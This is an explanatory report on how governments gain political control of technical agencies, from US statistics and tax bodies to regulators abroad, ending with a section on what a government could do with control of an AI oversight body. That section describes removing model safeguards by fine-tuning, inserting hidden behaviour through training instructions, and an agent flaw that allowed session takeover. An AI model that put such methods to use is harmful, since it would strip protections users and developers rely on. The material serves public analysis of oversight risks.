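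The government argued that blocking the arrangement hindered law enforcement. On 8 September 2026, Judge Cornelia Pillard replied for a unanimous appeals court that this was "a gripe with Congress, not the court". All three judges were Obama appointees. In May 2025, a Trump appointee had declined to block the agreement because its text followed the law. The plaintiffs in the later case succeeded by challenging what the IRS did in practice.

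The injunction is still preliminary, and the appeals court found the sharing "likely" unlawful, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. The injunction stops further transfers but does not take back the addresses ICE already received. Many immigrants without legal status had filed tax returns because the government told them to and promised confidentiality.

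### Two presidents and the jobs figures

In July 1971 Harold Goldstein, an official at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, told reporters that a fall in unemployment might be a statistical quirk. President Nixon, who believed that Jewish officials at the bureau were working against him, had his aide Fred Malek count them. Malek reported in a memo of 27 July that 13 of 35 senior officials fitted the "demographic criterion" they had discussed. Within two months the Labor Department had moved Goldstein and another senior Jewish official to lesser posts.

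The department called this a reorganisation. Malek later admitted making the count but denied any part in the transfers. Nobody has shown that the bureau changed a figure as a result. The administration had ended the bureau's monthly press briefings that March, and a congressional committee responded by calling the commissioner to testify about the figures every month.

President Trump went further on 1 August 2025, when he dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Hours earlier, the bureau had reported that employers added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it had cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Trump said, without offering evidence, that McEntarfer had rigged the numbers to make him look bad. Revisions are routine because many employers answer the monthly survey late. The commissioner sees the results only after the staff have finished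 them.

The White House replied that the revisions had become too large and that the bureau needed new leadership. The complaint about accuracy had merit, since the BLS announced in September 2025 that it had probably overstated job growth in the year to March by 911,000. But most of the overstatement made job growth look stronger in Biden's last year and Trump's first months, so it is poor evidence of a plot against Trump.

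Trump's first choice to replace McEntarfer was E. J. Antoni, an economist at a conservative think tank who had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report. The White House withdrew his nomination that September after some senators had doubts about him. Trump later chose Brett Matsumoto, an economist from the bureau. No evidence has emerged that anyone altered a figure before or after McEntarfer's dismissal. The bureau's first jobs report after the dismissal was also unwelcome, as it showed only 22,000 new jobs in August and revised June's gain to a loss. In Argentina, by contrast, the inflation estimate fell within days of the takeover of INDEC, the statistics institute.

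### The vaccine advisers

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends which vaccines Americans should get and when, and its advice affects what insurers must cover. On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members. He soon appointed replacements, several of whom had criticised COVID-19 vaccines. In December the new committee voted to end the recommendation that all babies receive a hepatitis B vaccine at birth.

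Kennedy accused the old committee of regulatory capture, saying that conflicts of interest had turned it into a rubber stamp for the industry. Among his evidence, he cited a 2009 inspector general's report that found omissions in 97% of advisers' disclosure forms. But that report covered all the advisory committees of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and most of the faults were in the paperwork. *Abandoning Americans to Disease* (2026), a minority staff report by House Oversight Democrats, accuses the administration of politicising the advisory committee and pushing out respected scientists.

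A health secretary may choose advisers who share his views, and bad choices can do great harm without counting as repurposing. Susan Monarez, whom the White House dismissed as CDC director in August 2025 after less than a month, made a more serious allegation. She told senators that Kennedy had demanded she approve the committee's recommendations in advance, which would mean dictating the result. Kennedy denied it and told senators he had never met with her privately.

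### Hungary's Media Council

Hungary is a borderline case, since the European Parliament declared in 2022 that the country was no longer a full democracy. Its Media Council belongs to the authority that manages the country's radio spectrum. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party created the council in 2010 and filled every seat, although the council's rules sound more independent than those of most American commissions. Parliament elects members to nine-year terms by a two-thirds majority, which Orbán's party held when it created the council.

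In September 2020 the council refused to renew the licence of Klubrádió, a Budapest talk station that often criticised the government. The council said the station had repeatedly broken the rules, chiefly by filing late reports on its quota of Hungarian music, and that the law required it to refuse. When the station applied for its old frequency in a new tender, the council rejected the bid over errors in the application. Klubrádió went off the air in February 2021 and continued online.

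The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Hungary had broken EU law. It found that the refusal was disproportionate to such minor breaches and violated freedom of expression. By then the station had been without a frequency for more than four years. The members' long terms had protected them from dismissal, but one party had given them their seats.

### What the Supreme Court decided in June 2026

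On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court issued two rulings on when a president may dismiss the head of an agency. *Trump v. Slaughter* concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a Democrat on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Trump had dismissed her in March 2025 because her service did not fit his administration's priorities, a reason the law did not allow.

The Court voted six to three to uphold the dismissal and strike down the for-cause removal protection. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, who must see that the laws are carried out. Since he cannot do that alone, other officers use his power for him, and he can answer for them only if he can dismiss them. Roberts found support for this in the debates of the first Congress in 1789.

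The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a unanimous 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners from dismissal on the theory that their work was mainly legislative and judicial. Roberts wrote that the FTC now makes binding rules, brings lawsuits and enforces about 80 statutes, all of which is executive work. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the Constitution never mentions dismissal and that the founders disagreed about it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Similar protections at dozens of other commissions probably no longer hold. The Court did not decide whether the president can also directly dismiss lower-ranking officers.

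The second ruling, *Trump v. Cook*, kept the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook in August 2025 over an allegation, which she denies, that she lied on mortgage applications before joining the board. The Court voted five to four to leave in place an order that keeps her in office while the case continues. Roberts again wrote for the majority, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh and the three dissenters from *Slaughter*.

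The Court relied on two lines of reasoning. First, Congress may protect the Federal Reserve's governors because the Fed follows a tradition of independent central banking that goes back to the first national banks. Second, the requirement of "cause" limits the president's reasons for removing a governor. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains that the stated reason must show real unfitness and not serve merely to obtain a "more congenial" replacement. The president must also give a governor notice and a chance to respond. The Court did not decide whether the mortgage allegation would be sufficient cause, so Trump may try again.

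The exception is narrow. According to Jones Day's *SCOTUS*, Congress may not give the Federal Reserve regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy. Sotomayor asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule. A long history is not a full answer, because an agency created to deal with a new danger cannot have a long history.

*Slaughter* does not explain the American cases described here, because the law never gave the BLS commissioner or the vaccine advisers for-cause protection, and the statute that created the FCC has no such clause. Carr told senators in December 2025, six months before the ruling, that the FCC was not an independent agency. The ruling matters more for bodies whose members did have the protection, and for party balance. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) points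 out that a president can now dismiss the other party's commissioners and leave their seats empty, as Trump has done at the FTC.

### Should elected leaders control agencies?

The democratic argument for presidential control of independent agencies is that voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. Caruso (2026), writing for the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm, argues in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* that officials at these agencies made policy, enforced it and judged disputes with no meaningful check.

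Some on the left agree. In *Don't Mourn Regulatory Independence*, former financial regulators Frotman and Kress argued before the ruling that agencies independent of the White House had not been independent of Wall Street. They see whether a troubled bank should limit bonuses as a political choice, and argue that calling the answer technical hides whose interests it serves. They condemned Trump's dismissals but wanted the next Democratic president to keep the power he had gathered. One of their main examples is the Comptroller of the Currency, who blocked state consumer protection laws before the 2008 financial crisis. This example is weak because the law already allowed the president to remove the Comptroller.

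In *America Needs Independent Regulators*, Phillips replies that regulators disappointed progressives because moderate presidents had appointed them, not because they were independent. If a president had money in regulated companies and a regulator refused to license those companies or pursue their competitors, he argues, the president could replace her with someone who would. Phillips already sees this danger in the FCC's threats against Trump's critics. He suggests letting a commission act only when it has members from two parties. Such rules would slow agencies down, and senators could paralyse an agency by refusing to confirm anyone.

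Control by elected politicians is easier to defend over an agency's priorities than over its decisions about one person or company, because elections do little to protect someone the majority dislikes. Voters can also hold a president to account only if they can hear criticism of him, and in the ABC case, according to the judge's findings, the official in charge of broadcast licences was punishing the network for broadcasting such criticism.

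### How far from dictatorship?

Established democracies have used some of the same methods as other governments. Hungarian officials used late paperwork against Klubrádió much as US postal officials had used a missed issue against *The Masses*. ABC changed its programmes before anyone had revoked a licence, just as Soviet editors made cuts before the censor saw a text. Nixon's taped remarks resemble what officials in Moscow or Buenos Aires might have said.

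The consequences in the United States were far milder than in the Soviet Union or present-day Russia. Stalin had the men who ran his census shot, while officials in Washington lost their jobs, and McEntarfer and Monarez could criticise the government in public afterwards. *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling* (Commander, 2026) reports that Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the FCC, called her own agency "a paper tiger" on the night of the ABC ruling and kept her seat. The owner of a Russian internet provider that repeatedly defies the telecom regulator risks imprisonment, whereas Disney sued its regulator and won an initial ruling in just over three months.

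Immigrants whose addresses went to ICE faced a more serious danger than the broadcasters did, because they could be detained and deported. There is no public count of how many were. The number of addresses shared became known because a court demanded it, whereas researchers took 64 years to find the 1943 census list.

Courts are also slow compared with elections. AliKhan ruled three weeks after the 2026 vote, too late to help the candidates *The View* had not invited. A court order also works only if the government obeys it. In October 2026 another judge, Timothy Kelly, ruled that the White House had probably retaliated unlawfully against three news organisations for their coverage when it barred them. NPR reported six weeks later that the White House was still limiting their access to the president.

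## What has protected agencies from political control?

Courts usually act only after political interference has occurred, so legislatures try to prevent it by giving agencies formal independence. To test whether this works, several researchers have compared agencies that have strong legal protection with agencies that have little.

### Does legal independence produce actual independence?

*Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) compares 87 regulators in 17 West European countries, in seven fields ranging from telecoms to food safety. Hanretty and Koop scored each agency's formal independence from its statute, using items such as the length of the head's term, the permitted grounds for dismissal and who controls the budget. Political instructions seldom leave a record, so they estimated actual independence from the careers of 321 agency heads. They measured how often the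 head changed within six months of a change of government, and how quickly heads turned over in general. If heads tend to leave when a new party takes power, politicians probably influence their departures.

Agencies with more formal independence had more actual independence, but the effect was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence (roughly an agency's typical distance from the average) raised actual independence by about 0.2 on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.82. An increase of one standard deviation in the rule of law, about the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, raised it by about 0.5. To make its financial regulator as independent as Germany's, Greece would have had to match Norway's rule of law and give the regulator nearly the strongest legal protection in the sample.

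The result depends heavily on the statistical model. Before adjustment for the rule of law and other differences, the correlation between formal and actual independence was close to zero (0.03). The effect also became statistically weaker when Hanretty and Koop counted departures within nine or twelve months of a new government instead of six. An agency head may also stay in office for years by doing what ministers want. Hanretty and Koop looked at the 26 heads who had served at least twelve years and found little sign of subservience, but that check would miss heads who obeyed for five or six years.

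That last weakness matters more because, in Western Europe, regulators with more legal independence were more likely to be run by people with ties to a governing party. In *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, Ennser-Jedenastik (2016) traced the party ties of about 700 people appointed to run more than 100 regulators in 16 countries between 1996 and 2013. He counted appointees as tied to a party if they had held office for it, stood as its candidate, worked for its politicians or joined it. Among the fifth of agencies with the least legal independence, 14% of appointees had ties to a party in government, compared with 35% among the fifth with the most. After adjusting for the agency's size and age, the country and other factors, he estimated that the probability of such an appointment rose from 3% at the bottom of the independence scale to 26% at the top.

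His explanation is that ministers who can overrule an agency don't need to care much who runs it. If the law stops them from giving orders, choosing the head becomes their best chance to influence what the agency does. By the same logic, the *Slaughter* ruling makes the initial appointment of an American commissioner less important and the threat of dismissal more important.

The cause could also run the other way, since countries with heavily politicised administrations may pass stronger independence laws to reassure investors. Ennser-Jedenastik partly answers this objection by showing that the pattern also holds within countries. National habits matter a great deal, since half of the appointees in Austria had ties to a governing party and none in Denmark or Finland did. Appointees with party ties also do not necessarily obey the party.

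The two studies are compatible. Appointing party allies to secure six-year posts lowers turnover, so an agency filled with the government's allies could still count as independent on Hanretty and Koop's measure. After a change of government, the same protection keeps those allies in office against the new ministers' wishes. Ennser-Jedenastik cites his own earlier finding that legal independence protected agency heads tied to opposition parties. Formal independence therefore seems to protect whoever holds the post, including the ruling party's choices on Hungary's Media Council.

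Legal protection still appears to help. *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (2016) compared competition authorities in 30 OECD countries and found that the more formally independent ones did better work. Formal accountability to politicians made no such difference.

### How often central banks come under pressure

Among technical agencies, political pressure is easiest to count at central banks, because analysts report on them every quarter in almost every country. Binder (2024), in *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence*, searched such reports on 118 central banks from 2010 onwards for mentions of political pressure or interference, and recorded whether the bank resisted or gave in. About 39% of the banks faced reported pressure at least once by 2019. In an average quarter 6% did, rising to 14% in the first quarter of 2019. Governments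 nearly always wanted looser monetary policy, which tends to stimulate the economy before it raises prices.

Legal independence had almost no relation to how often a central bank came under political pressure. Turkey's central bank ranked around the 90th percentile for legal independence but faced pressure in 60% of quarters. Binder's blog summary of the research, *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, notes that lower-income countries were an exception, with slightly less pressure where legal independence was stronger. Countries with more checks and balances also had less pressure. Even when a bank reportedly resisted, inflation tended to rise afterwards, perhaps because people expected it to give in eventually.

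These figures leave out pressure too subtle for analysts to notice. They may also understate how well the law protects central banks. A president who can give the central bank orders has no need to attack it in public, so Binder's data can show less pressure on an obedient bank than on a legally protected one. If that happens often, legal independence would appear useless in the data even where it worked.

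Other research suggests that the law is easy to get around. *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence* models bargaining between politicians and central bankers and predicts that populist governments will often subdue a nominally independent bank without changing its legal status. The paper also includes a data set of public pressure drawn from more than 9,000 analyst reports. In *(In)dependent Central Banks*, Ioannidou, Kokas and colleagues found that politically motivated appointments of governors reflect lower actual independence and are associated with worse inflation and less financial stability.

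### Why there is no general rate

*Political Pressure on Central Banks* (Binder, 2021) reports that about 6% of central banks face political pressure in an average quarter, 10% in an average year, and 39% over about nine years. If pressure struck 6% of banks at random each quarter, about 90% would have experienced it at least once in nine years. Since only 39% did, the same banks must have come under pressure repeatedly, while most faced none that analysts noticed.

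Pressure to cut interest rates differs from repurposing an agency, and central banks are unusual among technical agencies because they make prominent decisions on a regular schedule and investors pay people to watch them. Nobody publishes quarterly reports on political pressure at population registers or food laboratories. To calculate a rate for all technical agencies, a researcher would need a list of them and a common definition of interference, which the existing studies don't share. About 22% of the regulators' appointees in Ennser-Jedenastik's data had ties to a governing party, but most of those appointments probably led to nothing worse than a sympathetic regulator. The night-light study of exaggerated growth estimated an average error, not the share of statistical offices where figures were falsified.

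Evidence is especially scarce from countries where democracy is weakening. Yesilkagit, Papadopoulos and Coban (2025), in *The Global Retreat of the Regulatory State?*, call the fate of independent regulators under populist rule "largely unexplored", because most research has looked at ministries and the ordinary civil service. They suspect that many regulators are easier targets than courts or central banks, since few people would notice or defend them.

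The evidence that exists is discouraging. *From agents of the people to agents of authority?* (Dobbins and Labanino, 2025) studied regulators' dealings with interest groups in four post-communist countries. A summary of the research, The Loop's *There are no independent regulators under populist rule*, reports that groups with good connections to populist governing parties could expect to meet regulators about once a month, and politically excluded groups about once a year. This large gap in access doesn't prove the claim in the summary's title, because a regulator can meet the government's allies every month and still decide against them.

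A policy brief by the public affairs school at Rutgers University in Newark, Rutgers SPAA (2026), links democratic decline to less hiring on merit and less impartial decisions in public administration. The largest drop came early, as mild democratic erosion became more serious. A government that waits for an emergency before protecting its agencies may therefore act too late.

### Nixon's list, 1972

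None of these studies shows what happens when an official refuses an order, as happened at the IRS in 1972. On 11 September, President Nixon's lawyer, John Dean, gave the head of the IRS, Johnnie Walters, a list of several hundred people who worked for or supported George McGovern, Nixon's opponent in that autumn's election. Dean wanted the IRS to look into them. Walters warned him that this would be disastrous and took the list to his superior, Treasury Secretary George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. The IRS had made no progress when Dean asked about it two weeks later. Walters kept the list in a sealed envelope in his office safe and gave it to a congressional committee in 1973. The committee's staff found no evidence that the IRS had acted on it.

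Walters had no legal protection from dismissal, and Nixon had chosen him hoping he would be compliant. In May 1971 Nixon said on a White House tape that he wanted "a ruthless son of a bitch" in the job, who would go after his enemies and leave his friends alone. Nixon had already removed Walters's predecessor, Randolph Thrower, who had tried to warn him about political pressure on the agency.

Shultz's support probably made the difference. Nixon told Dean on 15 September that he would have to throw Shultz out of office if Shultz objected. He did not do so, and dismissing a respected Treasury secretary weeks before an election, over a request to audit the other side, would have been very damaging politically. Walters left the following spring, unpunished.

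He had not refused every request. That summer Nixon's aide John Ehrlichman pressed the IRS about the taxes of Lawrence O'Brien, the chairman of the Democratic National Committee. The agency normally left politically sensitive cases until after an election, but it interviewed O'Brien in August. When Walters and Shultz then said the matter was closed, Ehrlichman complained that they were stalling.

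### The citizenship question, 2019

In March 2018 the US Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Census Bureau's scientists had advised against the question because they expected fewer households with noncitizens to respond and thought existing government records would provide better citizenship data at lower cost.

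States, cities and campaign groups sued, and the lawsuits forced the government to hand over internal documents. These showed that Ross had wanted the question since early 2017 and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. On 27 June 2019 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the voting-rights explanation appeared to be "contrived", and sent the decision back to Ross. The government had said it needed to start printing the forms within days, and two weeks after the ruling President Trump gave up trying to add the question.

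The ruling gave the bureau only limited protection. A different majority of the Court held that the Constitution allows a citizenship question and that Ross was entitled to overrule the bureau's scientists. He lost because American law requires officials to give their real reasons for such decisions. He might well have won if he had given a reason that matched his own files. The printing deadline also helped the challengers, because it left little time to construct a better explanation.

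The Census Bureau's staff played a larger role in the next dispute. In July 2020 Trump ordered a count of immigrants without legal status so he could exclude them when dividing House seats among the states. The work ran late, and in January 2021 employees complained to the department's inspector general that managers were pressing them for figures the employees considered unreliable. The bureau's director stopped the work that week, and Trump left office a few days later.

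### Brazil's deforestation data, 2019

Brazil's National Institute for Space Research (INPE) uses satellite images to track deforestation in the Amazon. It publishes data from two systems. One sends quick alerts so that inspectors can catch people cutting down trees, and the other uses more detailed images to measure the total area cleared each year.

In July 2019, the alerts covered an area 278% larger than a year earlier. That month, President Jair Bolsonaro told foreign journalists that INPE's data were lies and suggested that its director, the physicist Ricardo Galvão, might be working for a campaign group. Galvão publicly defended the data and called the president's behaviour cowardly. The government dismissed him in early August and put an air force officer in temporary charge.

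Officials had one reasonable objection, which was that some of July's alerts may have referred to older damage, because INPE designed the alerts for quick enforcement and clouds can hide a clearing for months. INPE published the annual figures under its new management, and they settled the dispute. They put the loss for the year to July 2019 at 10,129 square kilometres, 34% more than the year before, which was a large rise but far smaller than the July alerts had suggested.

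Falsifying the data would have been difficult because American satellites supplied many of the images, anyone could download them, and Brazilian and foreign groups ran their own monitoring systems. The government could still delay publication. INPE's 2021 report, which showed the highest annual forest loss in fifteen years, was dated 27 October, but the government released it on 18 November, five days after the UN climate summit in Glasgow ended. Accurate data also did not prevent deforestation, because the government had weakened enforcement.

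Brazil's health regulator, Anvisa, also clashed with Bolsonaro. Its head, Antonio Barra Torres, openly contradicted him over COVID-19 vaccines and kept his job. The O'Neill Institute's *How the Brazilian Health Surveillance Agency Survived Bolsonaro's Attacks* gives job security as the first explanation. Anvisa's directors have five-year terms and the president cannot fire them, whereas Galvão's post gave him no such protection. Since 2019, nominees to the boards of Brazilian regulators have also needed at least ten years' experience in their sector.

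Barra Torres was also a retired rear admiral whom Bolsonaro had appointed. *The Unexpected Actor?* (2026) treats putting military officers in Brazil's autonomous regulators as a way for the government to gain influence over them. It failed in this case, so a political appointment does not always produce a political agency, at least when the appointee cannot be fired. This comparison covers only two agencies, though, and vaccines were popular in Brazil. Donadelli and Peci's *Regulatory independence and technical expertise under populism* proposes a broader test using four agencies that Bolsonaro attacked, two with formal independence and two without.

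### Greece's deficit, 2010

Before 2010, Greek governments reported budget deficits that were far too low, and Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, repeatedly declined to vouch for the figures. After the debt crisis began, Greece created a new statistical authority, ELSTAT, which answered to parliament instead of the finance ministry. Andreas Georgiou, who had spent about twenty years at the IMF, took charge of it in August 2010. That November he reported that the 2009 deficit had been 15.4% of GDP, up from the 13.6% Greece had reported in April. Part of the increase came from counting the losses of public enterprises that earlier figures had left out. Eurostat accepted the new figure without reservations and accepted his later ones too.

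Some Greek politicians and a member of ELSTAT's own board accused Georgiou of inflating the deficit to justify the spending cuts that Greece's lenders demanded. In 2013, prosecutors charged him with an offence that could carry a life sentence. The courts dropped and reopened the case several times before ending it in 2019. In 2017, another court gave him a suspended two-year sentence for breach of duty because he had sent the 2010 figures to Eurostat without putting them to a vote of the board. Under the European code of practice for statistics, the head of the office alone should decide such matters. Georgiou also lost a civil case over statements defending his figures, which Greek law treated as slander even if they were true.

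In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that his trial for breach of duty had been unfair, because Greece's highest court had not properly dealt with his request to consult the EU's own court. The ruling did not cancel the conviction.

The accusation against him had some initial plausibility, because Greece's lenders wanted cuts and a higher deficit strengthened their case. But the rules for counting public enterprises applied to every member state, and Eurostat kept accepting the figures for years, under different Greek governments. Nobody has shown that the corrected deficit was too high. The European institutions could protect the corrected figure because Greece had to report to them and needed their loans. Argentina was not borrowing from the IMF, and years of IMF criticism did little to change the inflation rate INDEC published.

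### Protecting the finding and protecting the person

| Case | What happened to the data or finding | What happened to the official | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nixon's list | The IRS did not act on the list | Walters left months later, unpunished | A superior who backed him |
| Citizenship question | The census went ahead without it | The bureau's chief scientist kept his post | A court, helped by a deadline |
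| Deforestation data | They stayed public | The government dismissed Galvão | Images that others could check |
| Greek deficit | The EU kept using the corrected figure | Georgiou faced years of prosecution and a conviction | Eurostat |

Galvão and Georgiou suffered even though their findings survived. Galvão lost his job although satellites could confirm his figures. Eurostat could accept Greece's accounts, but it had no power over the Greek prosecutors who pursued Georgiou. His successor could expect Europe to accept honest figures, but could also expect legal trouble at home. Some people in that position would probably choose a cautious estimate, which no outside check would flag as false.

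Courts have not always protected agencies. American judges blocked the citizenship question, but Greek judges convicted the statistician. Courts enforce whatever the law is, and Greek law gave prosecutors grounds to charge him. ELSTAT's independence was even used against him, since the conviction depended on who inside the authority had the right to approve a number.

A superior's support can work quickly. Shultz settled the matter in a conversation, while the census case took more than a year. But this protection ends when the superior leaves. In Argentina, the government pushed out both the statistician in charge of the price index and her superior.

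Professional norms mattered in all four cases, because someone first had to think the request was wrong. Recent experiments help explain when officials act on that belief. *The Organizational Dynamics of Bureaucratic Resistance to Undemocratic Pressures* (2026) presented 2,481 Brazilian officials with invented situations in which a political superior made an undemocratic demand. The officials were more willing to resist openly if colleagues and professional associations supported them and if they had a credible channel for complaints. People may be braver in a survey than at work, however, and Stanford Social Innovation Review notes that the survey began in 2023, after Bolsonaro had left office, when officials could presumably speak more freely. *Ethical transgressions and moral courage in bureaucracies under pressure*, by Kucinskas and Silveira, drew on interviews about real episodes with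 82 Brazilian and 79 American civil servants. It also found that supportive professional cultures helped people act on principle.

Managers also influence what their staff do. *A Bulwark of Democracy?* describes an experiment in which Norwegian civil servants were more inclined to object, or to think of leaving, when their manager seemed ready to go along with an undemocratic government. American civil servants in the same position were also more inclined to leave, but less inclined to raise their concerns with the manager. If they behave this way in practice, a compliant manager would gradually lose the people most likely to refuse, without dismissing anyone.

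Norms help less when officials disagree about what is happening. *Career Civil Servants' Socially Embedded Responses to Democratic Backsliding* (2025), which studies the Israeli government's attempt to curb institutions that constrain it, argues that civil servants in a polarised society disagree, as other citizens do, about whether democracy is in danger. Walters's judgement was easier, because almost anyone in his agency would have recognised that a list of the president's opponents was meant for political use.

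### Are these survivors' stories?

People remember these four cases because the protections at least partly worked. The same protections may have failed many times elsewhere, in which case these successes would be weak evidence of how well they work.

These protections have often failed. Thrower resisted Nixon and lost his job. Argentina's statisticians objected to the false inflation figures but did not stop them, and the psychiatrist who declared General Grigorenko sane could not keep him out of a special hospital. Turkey's Constitutional Court unblocked Twitter only after the local elections. Eurostat doubted Greek figures for years before 2010 but could not correct them. None of the protections is reliable, and listing only the successes would make each one look better than it is.

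Comparing the failures with the successes suggests that a protection holds when a ruler would lose something important at the time by overriding it. Nixon would have had to dismiss Shultz just before an election, and Greece needed European loans. Bolsonaro could dismiss a director with little consequence to himself, but he could not switch off foreign satellites. This explanation fits the cases, but it was devised after looking at them, and it is easy to find an explanation that fits so few. It is also little reason for confidence where a ruler has no election to lose and no lenders to satisfy.

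The selection can also work the other way, because quiet refusals may never become public. The public learned of Nixon's list only because the Watergate scandal led Dean to testify about the White House's treatment of its opponents. Officials who quietly ignore an improper request have good reason never to mention it, so there may be many more refusals than anyone has recorded. The studies of many agencies partly avoid both problems, since they include agencies where nothing dramatic happened, and they suggest that legal protection helps somewhat on average. But the studies of regulators mostly cover rich democracies, where the rule of law was already fairly strong.

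A single refusal can also give a misleading impression of an agency. In 1969, under political pressure, the IRS set up a special unit to watch activist groups. It compiled files on more than 11,000 people and organisations, many chosen for their politics rather than for any sign of unpaid tax. The unit was still operating in September 1972, when Walters locked Dean's list in his safe. Walters's successor closed it in August 1973.

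## What could a government do with political control of an AI oversight body?

A government that controlled an AI oversight body could misuse whatever powers the body had. The US testing centre, CAISSI (called CAISI until autumn 2026), can only test models and report on them. But in 2026 other parts of the US government took two models offline, reportedly chose which companies got new models early, and tried to cut a developer off from its customers. They used export law, White House pressure and military purchasing rules. These actions show what political control of AI can involve.

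### What testers can see

Some testers can only ask a model questions, while others might hold a complete copy of it. Each kind of access permits different misuse.

| Access | What the holder can do | Misuse it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Query access | Send prompts and read the answers, often before release | Check how the model describes the government, and publish only convenient results |
| Safeguards off | Get answers that the public version refuses to give | Use the model for hacking, weapons work or surveillance that the developer forbids |
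| Model weights | Run, copy and retrain the model without the developer's knowledge | Do all of the above unobserved, or build a secretly altered version |
| User logs | Read what people asked, and when | Find critics and punish them |
| Training instructions | Read the rules and examples that shape the model, or change them if the holder can edit them | Press for different political answers, or insert hidden behaviour |
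| Unpublished security flaws | Learn how to break into the model, or into software that the model has examined | Keep the flaws for spying instead of getting them fixed |

Testers have a good reason to want the safeguards off. A model that refuses to help with a biological weapon may still be able to help, and testers can check this using a version without refusals. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* describes how OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute such versions of its models in 2025. The US centre, CAISI, found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take over a session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. If the centre had told only an intelligence service, that service would have had a way into users' accounts until somebody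 else found the flaws.

Access to a model's weights permits the most misuse, partly because safeguards are easy to remove. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) removed the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. They used OpenAI's own retraining service, which the company could monitor, but someone who has the weights can retrain a model without such a service.

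A developer also cannot see how its model is used once the model runs on government computers. The US military uses a special version of Anthropic's model Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model once it is on military systems. A built-in monitor scores the prompts for risk, but Anthropic does not receive the scores. The company's limits on military use exist only in a contract. The Pentagon got this access as a customer, but an oversight body that had the weights could use the model just as privately.

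Safety testing does not require user logs. Police can already get individual conversations from AI companies with a court order, but an agency that held all the logs could search them without first naming a suspect. The logs would also reveal more than the Dutch population register, which recorded only a few facts about each person, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, legal troubles and politics.

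Security flaws are closer to existing policy. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. Participation is voluntary, whereas China requires companies to report flaws within 48 hours. The American clearinghouse's stated purpose is to get flaws fixed, but the NSA also breaks into foreign computers, and the order does not forbid it from using the clearinghouse's information for that purpose. The order does call for limits on use and disclosure when developers submit their models, but it does not specify whether they should provide query access or weights.

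### The testing centre goes quiet

On 1 May 2026, the US centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. The next month, officials told it to stop publishing. Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of them and that the administration was increasingly worried that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre was to keep testing and share its results within the government.

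The worry is reasonable, because a detailed report on a model's hacking abilities could help criminals choose their tools. It is a weaker reason to withhold findings about Chinese models that anyone can download, since users need to know about their faults. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, made a similar point in a letter of 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible" and noted that its earlier reports had warned businesses about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models.

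Officials said the centre had paused publishing while they carried out the June order, whose longest deadline was 60 days. More than three months after that deadline, the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing. By then it also had no permanent leader. The administration had hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, his successor had resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute was filling in.

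The White House had been taking a larger role in the centre since spring. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to manage it jointly with him, according to The Information, as relayed by Reuters. Under the October plan, three senior staff members would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. Cairncross would therefore supervise some of the people whose work he had helped keep from the public. In October, Trump also put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of coordinating AI policy.

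There is a case for this arrangement, because a small office may need the president's staff to get its warnings heard and to win a bigger budget. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions about AI. The June order did not mention the centre. It gave the main work to the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency, and only required them to consult the Commerce Department. Some officials thought the order had assigned a new group to do what the centre was already doing.

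But the arrangement also gives the president's advisers influence over the careers of the people who produce the results. No evidence has emerged that anyone changed a finding. If someone did, outsiders would be unlikely to notice, because they would have no published result to compare with their own tests. Argentina at least published its false inflation rate, so critics could measure how wrong it was.

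### The June order and secret benchmarks

The same June order set up a form of pre-release review. It directed the NSA and other agencies to develop classified benchmarks (standard tests) of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day window.

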